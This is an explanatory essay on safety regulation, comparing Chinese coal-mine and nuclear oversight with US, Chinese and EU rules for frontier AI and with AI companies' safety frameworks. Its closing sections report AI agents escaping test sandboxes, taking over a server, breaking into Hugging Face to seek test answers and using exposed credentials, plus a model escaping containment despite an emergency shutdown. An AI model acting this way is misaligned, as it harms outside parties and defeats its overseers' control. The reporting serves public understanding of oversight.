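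The death rate at connected companies was two to three times that at unconnected ones, after allowing for size, industry, province and the state's shareholding. The pattern also held within companies as connected executives joined and left. In years without a fatal accident, Fisman and Wang found no press reports of major safety violations at connected companies. The rate of such reports at comparable unconnected companies was 4.6%, but the numbers were small and the difference could be due to chance. After a fatal accident, the two groups had almost identical rates, which suggests that connections protected companies from inspection only before a fatal accident.

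Companies choose their executives, so this study can't prove that political connections cause deaths. A company planning dangerous work might hire a former mayor to deal with the consequences. Fisman and Wang think this unlikely, because connected companies' share prices fell by as much as 9% relative to others in the 30 trading days after a fatal accident. Investors would presumably have reacted less if the companies had hired these executives to handle accidents.

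### Did the death ceilings save lives?

In 2004, the Chinese government gave every province a "death ceiling", an annual limit on accidental deaths. Provinces divided their limits among their cities. In 2005, provinces began to adopt "no safety, no promotion" rules, which made officials' promotions depend on staying within the limit. By mid-2014, 20 of the 31 provinces had such a rule.

Fisman and Wang used the rules' different starting dates to estimate their effect. In provinces that adopted them between 2008 and 2013, the death rate fell by 86% at connected companies and by 30% at unconnected ones. This pattern is consistent with officials starting to inspect companies they used to leave alone. But the rules also gave officials a reason to hide deaths, and connected companies were probably best placed to help them. Fisman and Wang also found that accidents killing three or more people,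 which are harder to hide, were more common at connected companies. This supports their finding about connections more than their finding about the rules.

In a second study, published in 2017, Fisman and Wang examined the death totals that provinces reported. The totals were often just below a province's ceiling and rarely just above it. Better safety would reduce deaths, but it wouldn't normally make the totals cluster just below the ceiling. Officials could have stayed under it honestly by closing mines late in the year, when they were close to it. But according to the American Economic Association, which published the study, Fisman and Wang think it highly likely that officials manipulated the reports.

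Manipulated figures are unlikely to explain most of the long-term improvement in coal mining, because deaths fell so much. Official figures show almost 7,000 deaths in 2002 and a few hundred a year by the late 2010s. To produce that fall by false reporting alone, officials would have had to start hiding more than nine in ten deaths. Wright (2021), in *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record*, concludes that it is "almost impossible" that the figures conceal a lack of real progress. He credits economic development and labour-market changes, but thinks state policy was central to how fast and how far deaths fell.

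Wright was once more skeptical of the statistics. When the official death rate fell from 56.4 per 100 million tonnes in 2011 to 37 in 2012, he told Radio Free Asia that such an improvement in one year was hard to believe. Around the same time, authorities in Gansu province punished 33 mining and government officials after a whistle-blower revealed that they had covered up a flood that killed four workers. The long decline can be real even if the figures for particular years and provinces are false.

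False records remain a problem. On 22 May 2026, a gas explosion at the Liushenyu mine in Shanxi killed at least 82 people. Caixin Global's *China mine blast exposes illegal labor, untaxed coal trade* (2026) reports that more than 100 of the miners underground were unregistered and had no tracking devices, because they worked in areas hidden from inspectors. Illegal production persists in both private and state-owned mines, according to Caixin. The explosion was China's deadliest coal-mine gas accident in more than a decade, so disasters of this size have become rarer.

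### Why do China's nuclear plants have a better record?

China's nuclear power stations are also mostly state-owned, but outsiders often judge them well regulated. The country has run power reactors since 1991 without reporting an accident that released dangerous amounts of radiation. IAEA reviewers visited its nuclear regulator in 2010 and 2016 and gave broadly favourable reports.

One reason is that the nuclear regulator has far fewer sites to watch. A handful of large state companies run the reactors, and the regulator can station inspectors at each plant, whereas coal inspectors once had to cover thousands of mines, often in remote places. There is also less room for the local deals that Jia and Nie describe, because only the central government can approve a reactor, while a county official can open or protect a small coal mine.

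The nuclear companies also bought early reactors from France, Canada and Russia, along with training and operating rules, and they take part in international peer reviews. The industry's leaders know that one serious accident could stop its expansion, much as American utilities knew after Three Mile Island.

Putting safety first was also less disruptive in nuclear power than in coal mining. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, the Chinese government stopped approving new reactors and inspected every plant. Nuclear power then supplied only about 2% of the country's electricity. A similar pause in coal mining would have threatened the source of about 70% of China's energy, and the income of the towns and officials that depended on mining.

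This record is limited as evidence because the nuclear regulator, though separate from the companies it inspects, answers to the same government that owns them and wants more reactors. The public may also learn of problems late. In June 2021, CNN reported that the French company Framatome had written to the American government to warn of a possible radiation danger at the Taishan plant in southern China. The Chinese regulator announced only afterwards that about five of the reactor's more than 60,000 fuel rods were damaged. It said that no radiation had leaked outside, and the operator shut the reactor down for repairs several weeks later. The fault seems to have been minor.

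### Regulators and honest reporting

The evidence gives little reason to expect that a change of owner alone would make an AI developer more careful. British railways did not become more dangerous after privatisation, and China's state mines became more dangerous while still state-owned. Public ownership does seem to have one specific weakness, in that regulators find public bodies harder to punish. The evidence for this comes mainly from two American environmental laws, but the theory behind it should apply wherever a government owns something it needs to keep open.

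The evidence more strongly supports having a regulator that is independent of the people it inspects. Central supervision of Chinese mines coincided with fewer deaths than provincial control, and companies run by former officials had more deaths than their competitors. The regulator in these cases was always part of the same state, so its distance from the local people who profit seems to be what matters. American nuclear history supports the same conclusion. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that reactors whose operating licences took longer to review later had fewer reportable safety events, even after allowing for many other differences. Slow reviews may not have caused this, since they could also reflect unmeasured differences between the plants or their owners.

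Counts of reported faults depend on honest reporting as well as safety, as British Airways' experience showed. Bizet (2017) studied significant safety events at French nuclear stations and found that local monitoring made managers follow the reporting rules more closely but did not change how carefully they ran the plants. China's death ceilings distorted counts in the opposite direction by rewarding officials for low numbers. Deaths are better evidence than near misses because they are harder to hide, but someone whose career doesn't depend on the total still needs to check the count.

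### From frequent accidents to rare ones

These findings are weak evidence about frontier AI, because the studies count common events, while the greatest concern about AI is a catastrophe that has never happened. The rates of common accidents and rare disasters can move in opposite directions, as the Ladbroke Grove crash showed.

A clean record also rules out only very high risks. Suppose a country's reactors have run for a combined 600 years without a meltdown. If the chance of a meltdown were one in 200 per reactor each year, there would still be about a 5% chance of such a record. The record is therefore good evidence only against a risk higher than one in 200, which would already be intolerable. Frontier AI has a much shorter history, so its record rules out even less.

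Researchers studying reactors or mines can use small failures as warning signs because engineers understand how these failures lead to large ones. Methane in a mine can explode, and inspectors know what concentration is dangerous. Nobody has established a similar link between an AI model's everyday faults, such as false answers or leaked data, and the chance that it will help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control.

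The incentives may also differ. Hausman's explanation for better safety depends on the revenue lost when a regulator closes an unsafe reactor, but an AI model with a dangerous ability can keep earning money until someone misuses it. Even with better data, researchers would have few developers to compare, and no government is known to run a frontier AI developer.

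## Who can stop a dangerous model in the United States and in China?

American developers can release a frontier model without government approval. Chinese officials must approve a chatbot before it opens to the public, but their tests deal mainly with political content and other forbidden material. Both governments can act after a release, as the US government did in June 2026, when Anthropic switched off its two strongest models for more than two weeks.

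The table follows a new model through the main steps in each country.

| Step | Who must the developer tell? | Who may test the model? | Who can refuse? | What if the developer goes ahead anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: training and internal use | California's emergency office, through summaries of risk | The developer and anyone it invites | The developer | State fines for failing to report |
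| US: release | The public, through a published report | Federal testers, if the developer agrees | The developer; the Commerce Department, if it demands an export licence | State fines for not publishing; fines or prison for breaking export controls |
| China: training | An ethics committee, often the company's own | The committee, and outside experts for high-risk projects | The committee or the experts | Unclear until officials settle how to enforce the rules |
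| China: public release | The internet regulator | The developer or a firm it hires, then the regulator | The regulator | Orders to correct or suspend the service, and possible fines |

### An American model, from training to release

An American company needs no permission to train a frontier model, and it doesn't have to tell the federal government. President Biden's 2023 executive order made developers report very large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

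The most important binding rules are in California's SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties fall on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company, which gives officials some information about unannounced models.

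The U.S. Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can test a model before release only if the developer agrees, and it has no power to block the release. CAISI has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

The White House briefly considered going further. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, then spoke of a process in which future models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created only a voluntary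 arrangement:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether its model is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
4. The government helps the developer choose those partners, such as organisations that protect critical infrastructure.

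The 30 days come before a limited release to partners, so the public may have to wait longer. The threshold covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground. The order also bars using this arrangement to create a compulsory licence. The NSA doesn't build the models, but it uses them in its own cyber operations, so it may want the strongest ones quickly. That makes it less independent than a body whose only job is safety.

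When the company releases the model, SB 53 requires it to publish a report on its assessment of catastrophic risks. The company must disclose whether outsiders took part, but it doesn't have to involve any. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company covered by the law's strictest duties.

No California official can refuse permission to release a model. A company breaks the law if it releases a model that should be held back under its own framework, but the company wrote the framework and can revise it if it publishes its reasons. In 2024 California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills it studied from California, New York, Illinois and Michigan.

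After release, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Earlier drafts of the act would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required outside evaluation, but the final law does neither. Illinois has approved a bill that requires outside evaluation.

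### Will the state laws last?

The Trump administration wants a single, lighter national law to replace the states' rules. In December 2025 the president created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states with "onerous" ones. The law firm Pillsbury reported in June 2026 that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws. The Justice Department had also joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

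An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so California's and New York's laws remain in force unless Congress or a court overrides them. A company may still do the minimum while it waits to see whether that happens.

A national law could also weaken protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The RAISE Act has no such protection, although New York's general employment law protects workers who report a substantial danger to public safety. An engineer in California who notices a danger but doesn't work on safety may also have to rely on general employment law.

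### How Washington withdrew two models

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump's order ruled out compulsory licensing under its testing arrangement, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department used an "is-informed" letter, which can impose a licence requirement on one company without a general rule. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter treated giving any foreign person access as an export, even if that person worked for Anthropic. The requirement covered foreign users inside the United States as well as abroad, and Anthropic turned both models off for everyone in response.

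Officials worried about a possible way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for some hacking-related tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the government had not given it detailed written evidence, according to Greenberg Traurig, another law firm. The government did not publish its order, so outsiders could not judge who was right. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* had to rely on Anthropic's description of the order.

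The government lifted the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to what the company called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" (Fortune, 2026). The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules. Anthropic restored Fable 5 after adding new safeguards. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

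The government can therefore stop an American model within a day, and a developer that wilfully ignores an export control risks criminal charges. But export controls restrict foreigners' access, so they offer no obvious way to deal with a model that is dangerous when Americans use it. They would also have come too late if Anthropic had released the model's weights openly, because people abroad would already have had copies.

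The episode may have made Fable 5 safer, since Anthropic changed its safeguards under pressure. But other developers can't easily tell from this case which faults would lead officials to stop their next model, because the government published neither a standard they could test against nor the evidence that had persuaded it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up for frontier models:

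1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and models that break into computer systems without anyone intending it.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

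The accord could improve safety culture by letting bad news reach the board without passing through the product team. NASA lacked a reliable channel of this kind before the *Challenger* launch. But the accord has no penalties, sets no limit on speed, and doesn't give the auditor a veto. A board committee can delay a release only if the company lets it.

Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks presented it as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signatories accepted that governments might eventually turn the measures into law. Until then, a company that skips a layer risks embarrassment, and perhaps a lawsuit if it has misled customers or investors.

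### A Chinese model, from training to release

In China, the first check on a company's AI project is an ethics review before work begins. On 2 April 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other institutions issued final rules requiring companies, universities and research institutes to set up committees for these reviews. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), a newsletter from a Chinese AI safety organisation, notes that the draft had required committees only "where conditions permit". The final version dropped that exception.

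A company can pay an outside service centre to do the review. Certain high-risk projects also need a second review by experts. A service centre can do either review, but not both for the same project, so it can't approve its own work.

These rules create a formal step at which reviewers can refuse a Chinese developer's project, a step that American law doesn't require. The reviewers may not be very independent, because a company's own committee depends on the company for its budget and its members' careers. Officials have yet to settle details that will determine the rules' effect, including how reviewers should assess risk and what skills they need. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, is helping to write those standards and may also open a review centre.

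The stronger check comes before public release. In 2023, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued rules jointly with six other agencies. They require any generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. In practice this covers general chatbots. The developer tests the model itself or hires a firm to do it, then applies to the CAC's provincial office. Officials run their own tests, and the national office makes the final decision. A company whose application fails can correct the model and apply again.

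The main technical standard for these tests began as a document that TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published in 2024. It lists 31 risks, and testers check the model's answers in several ways:

- They put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions that it ought to refuse.
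- It must refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of questions that it ought to answer. This stops a company from passing with a model that refuses to discuss anything sensitive.

A pass mark of this kind suits common faults, where the average matters, but it is a poor test for catastrophic ones. A model could give 999 acceptable answers and one that helps somebody spread a dangerous disease.

A company that opens a public service without approval can expect an order to suspend it, and local offices of the CAC have issued such orders. Officials can also inspect an approved service and require the company to explain its training data and algorithms. Since November 2025, companies have had to report relatively serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. But that rule covers network failures and breaches, so it might not apply to a worrying result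 in a company's laboratory. The 2023 rules let users complain to regulators but don't protect employees who do so.

The 2023 rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt models that are not, so a company can develop and use a powerful model internally without filing it with the CAC. The rules are also poorly suited to open-weight releases. A foreign user can download a published model and run it without the Chinese service's filters, and approval of that service is little evidence of what the model can do without those filters. The export controls that Beijing proposed in October 2026 could give officials another way to prevent such a release.

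### What does *anquan* cover?

The security assessment examines *anquan*, which means both safety and security. In Chinese policy, the word covers public order, information control and national security as well as technical faults. The first group of risks in the 2024 standard concerns "core socialist values" and includes calls to overthrow the government or divide the country. Other groups cover discrimination, unfair commercial practices, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

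Foreign readers can therefore overestimate how much a Chinese "AI safety" rule has to do with weapons or loss of control, and underestimate what companies learn from following it. A Chinese developer already has staff who test models before launch, and knows that officials may refuse a release. It could use the same staff and procedures to look for dangerous abilities, but it would need different tests and people who understand them.

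Chinese officials do recognise those other dangers. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in September 2024, covers misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the 2025 version gives more attention to loss of human control. The framework is guidance, so a company can ignore parts of it and still get its chatbot approved. TC260 also told developers in its 2024 standard to pay attention to deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons, but it set no pass mark for these risks.

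This could change as TC260 writes more standards. In a 90-page report on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, the committee identifies 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, according to Concordia AI. Most of the threats are practical, such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but the committee also recommends limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Tests for agents could become part of the approval process, as the chatbot tests did after starting as a technical document.

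### Strict control without a slow pace

Beijing can control content tightly without wanting AI companies to slow down. In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies published final rules on AI companions, chatbots designed for continuing emotional relationships. An earlier draft would have required a person to take over the conversation in emergencies, such as when a user was thinking about suicide. The final version requires only "necessary intervention measures", such as offering help and contacting a guardian or emergency contact. Concordia AI thinks the original requirement would have been difficult for companies to meet at scale.

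The same rules became stricter for children. Companies may not offer minors virtual partners or family members, and users under 14 need a parent's consent. The agencies were therefore willing to ban a product when they saw clear harm to a group they wanted to protect. They eased other duties so the industry could keep growing, which also fits the government's targets for spreading AI through the economy.

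Three groups of Chinese legal scholars have proposed a national AI law. The latest proposal, from Nanjing University, would ban uses such as terrorism and large-scale unlawful surveillance, and set extra requirements for high-risk systems. But two articles in state media in April 2026 opposed a comprehensive law, partly on the grounds that it would be too rigid for a technology that changes so quickly. American opponents of state-level AI laws make much the same argument.

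Without such a law, responsibility stays divided among many bodies. The CAC approves public services, the industry ministry leads on ethics review, TC260 writes standards and the commerce ministry handles export controls. Having more bodies makes it more likely that someone will notice a problem. But none of them is clearly responsible for stopping a model because it could cause a catastrophe, and a warning sent to the wrong office may not be passed on. The United States has a similar weakness, since CAISI tests models, the NSA sets the threshold for hacking ability and another part of the Commerce Department controls exports.

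### Why Shanghai AI Laboratory can test but not inspect

Shanghai AI Laboratory has some of China's strongest expertise in testing AI for serious dangers. Its researchers can download open-weight models and pay to use others over the internet, as any customer could. They also build tools for monitoring other developers' systems. Concordia AI describes one called AgentDoG, which flags unsafe behaviour by an AI agent and identifies where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm could follow. The laboratory released the tool openly, along with a test set of 500 human-checked agent interactions.

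The laboratory is a research institute, not a regulator, and no published rule is known to let it demand a company's unreleased models, training records or internal test results. The CAC can demand information about public services, but its tests concentrate on content. Much of China's expertise on catastrophic danger is therefore in the laboratory, while the power to refuse a release belongs to the CAC.

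Officials could connect the two by asking the laboratory to test models for them, and they may already do so privately. Companies might resist, because the laboratory also builds its own models and could learn its rivals' secrets.

CAISI also depends on developers' cooperation. It has the advantage of formal agreements with five leading American companies to test their models before release, but any of these companies could presumably withdraw, and one that expected a bad result would have the most reason to.

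### European rules reach both countries

Developers in both countries must also follow the EU's AI Act if they offer models there. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties also apply to open-weight models.

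The Commission can demand access to a model for its own evaluation, order a company to restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million, compared with $1 million for one violation in California. CSIS concludes that the European system covers more models, risks and harms than any current American state law. But a developer can avoid the European rules by staying out of the European market, and a recall can't undo an open-weight release.

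### When the government wanted fewer limits

A government can also push a developer to be less cautious, as the US Defense Department did in its dispute with Anthropic. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the facts, most of them undisputed. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

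Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons partly on safety grounds. It told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such work, given how serious a mistake could be. The engineers at Morton Thiokol had similarly warned an important government customer against using their product in untested conditions. Anthropic's objection to surveillance depended less on whether Claude would make mistakes than on the company's view that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address.

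On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave it three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the government to dangers such as sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The judge later pointed out that these threats conflicted, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

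Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth formalised the supply-chain designation on 3 March. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they took effect, and the government offered no evidence against that estimate.

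The case also shows how little control a developer has once a government runs its model. Anthropic's limits existed only in the contract, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them on the version of Claude the department used. Nor could it directly see what the department did with the model. The government at first justified the designation partly by claiming that Anthropic had secret access to deployed models, but later dropped that argument. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

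Two courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and had not given it a fair chance to respond, and that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under the procurement law he had used. Her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier. She said a permanent injunction would follow in a separate order, and she refused the government's request to delay it for a week.

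Anthropic had challenged a second designation, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, in the federal appeals court in Washington, DC. In April the court refused to suspend the designation, describing the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" during a military conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" because weighing the risks of new technology was part of his job. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes from the opinion, reports that the department had ordered its staff in March to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

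The appeals court's decision lets the department keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, while Judge Lin's ruling rejects the wider bans on dealing with Anthropic. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, and they had not yet answered in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks they will probably agree, because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, other suppliers know that they can lose far more than the contract itself if they refuse a military use on safety grounds.

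## What do American AI companies do when safety and speed conflict?

American AI companies have sometimes chosen safety and sometimes speed. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back work on their most advanced models, citing safety. That same year, Anthropic dropped its strictest promise to stop training, and OpenAI resumed a set of hacking tests one day before its models began to break out of their test environment. These choices are easiest to judge when a company gave something up or had already written down what it would do.

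### What the companies promised in advance

A safety framework lets a company decide how to handle the conflict before a launch date is at stake. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares the frameworks of 12 companies, most of them American. Nine of the frameworks gave conditions for holding back a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

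Many of these promises are vague. Stelling and colleagues scored the same companies' frameworks. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria drew on aviation, nuclear power and other older industries, so the low scores partly reflect how new the field is. But a company that matched its best-scoring peer on each criterion would have scored 54%.

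Companies often use the vaguest wording for the hardest decisions. They wrote that they "may consider" a pause or would act "as appropriate", and often didn't make clear who had the final say. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, although Anthropic scored 75%.

Some safety frameworks let a company lower its standards if a rival has already done so. OpenAI's April 2025 version allows it to adjust its requirements when another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Under its framework, Meta considers whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a dangerous ability may count for less if another company's model already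 has it.

The argument for such clauses is reasonable. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a careless company's model, a careful company protects few people by withholding its own, and it loses customers to the careless one. But the clauses also tie everyone's standards to those of the least careful developer. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies which measure risk against their competitors could weaken their standards together, without any of them appearing to take a large step.

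### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to stop

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safety measures did not keep up with its models' abilities. Version 3, published in February 2026, removed that general promise and separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company says it would still delay development, mainly if it were ahead of its rivals and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

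Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that no company could put the strongest security measures in place without government help. It replaced the old promise with regular public reports on the risks of its models and a published list of safety goals.

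Gan's model of racing labs gives some support to the argument against pausing alone, since one lab's restraint in the model achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would. But a quarter of a large reduction in risk is still valuable. A promise to stop is most useful when the company would rather not keep it, and the new version of the framework leaves more to the leaders' judgment in that situation. California law requires companies to follow their own frameworks, so a looser framework also gives the state less to enforce.

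Version 3 gives a mixed result on the test that Barkett and colleagues proposed for distinguishing learning from drift. Anthropic had learned that tests are difficult to interpret, but the argument about weaker developers was about its rivals.

### Safety reports that came late

Companies have also released models before telling the public how they tested them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published the model card about three weeks later. The year before, at an international summit in Seoul, Google had promised to be open about its models' risks. OpenAI launched its "deep research" agent in February 2025 and also took about three weeks to publish a safety report. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier.

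When a report is late, outsiders lose the chance to object before the release, and the company shows that it doesn't treat publication as a condition of launching. The testing may still have been done on time, since a company can finish its tests and be slow to write them up. But there is some evidence of hurried testing too. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers days to examine new models, compared with months in the past.

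### How OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. They were GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger prototype that it never meant to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep them off the internet. The models, running as many separate agents, found a previously unknown flaw in software inside OpenAI's network and used it to get out. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

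OpenAI's later technical report shows that its staff had earlier chances to recognise the danger.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents leave each other messages on an internal server and reach the internet without permission. An internal team notices some of this. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a hacking test. The staff on call advise that the test doesn't have to stop. |
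| 5 July | After the server fails, staff discover that agents had taken control of it, and they take it offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests with new restrictions. |
| 8 July | Agents begin to get out through a different flaw. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an unidentified AI system has attacked it. |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own network. |
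| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to the attack and informs Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

This looks like structural secrecy. One team had seen the agents' message board in May, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not recognize its significance in early July. They repaired the flaw they knew about and restarted the tests within two days. The dates don't show that a deadline or a rival caused this haste, and the staff may simply have underestimated what the models could do.

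OpenAI also monitored its customers' use of AI more closely than its own tests. It concluded in its report that the safeguards on its released products would have recognised the attack as unsafe. Companies have strong commercial reasons to monitor how customers use a product, because customers and journalists notice failures. Before July 2026, they had less reason to expect that an internal test could harm people outside the company.

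Once OpenAI knew what had happened, it told Hugging Face within a day and the public a day later. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so it is unclear whether OpenAI would have gone public by itself. In its first statement, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally. According to the technical report, that discovery came three days after Hugging Face's announcement and six days after the break-in ended.

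OpenAI added details as pressure grew. On 28 July it acknowledged that its models had used exposed passwords or similar credentials to enter accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. Fortune (2026) contrasted this short update with the 23-page report that Hugging Face published at about the same time. OpenAI published its own technical report at least four weeks after its first statement. In it, OpenAI disclosed the warnings it had missed in May and June, which outsiders could hardly have discovered, and conceded that some of them could have prompted an earlier response. It also asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour and publish their own findings.

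Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI and disclosed three break-ins during safety tests of its own models the same month. In early August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that recent models from both companies had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its routine evaluations.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped research runs in which its strongest models could execute code or reach the internet, then let each resume once it met new security rules. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had "critical" hacking ability. OpenAI's framework requires strong safeguards for a model at that level during development, so the company slowed its work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing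 a model because of its hacking ability.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the company's latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it studied smaller ones.

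The same statement describes new monitoring rules. Software now monitors the models' internal activity and actions during training and tests that involve tools, and sends anything suspicious for more thorough automated checks. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. On 27 June, by contrast, the staff on call had let a suspicious test continue. The new rule puts the burden of proof back on those who want to continue, as Barkett and colleagues think it should.

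OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. A company that wanted only to look careful could have chosen a measure that used less computing power. But the new rules did not prevent another escape. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a research model escaped a restricted training environment on 20 September, and that OpenAI's emergency shutdown failed. OpenAI paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months.

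On 18 November OpenAI published a general account of its safeguards. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and now monitored every internal use that involved tools. OpenAI also accepted that isolated environments alone could not contain such models. These were probably the pauses of the summer and September, so the post is better evidence of a changed routine than of a new sacrifice.

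### Did the pauses suit OpenAI's business?

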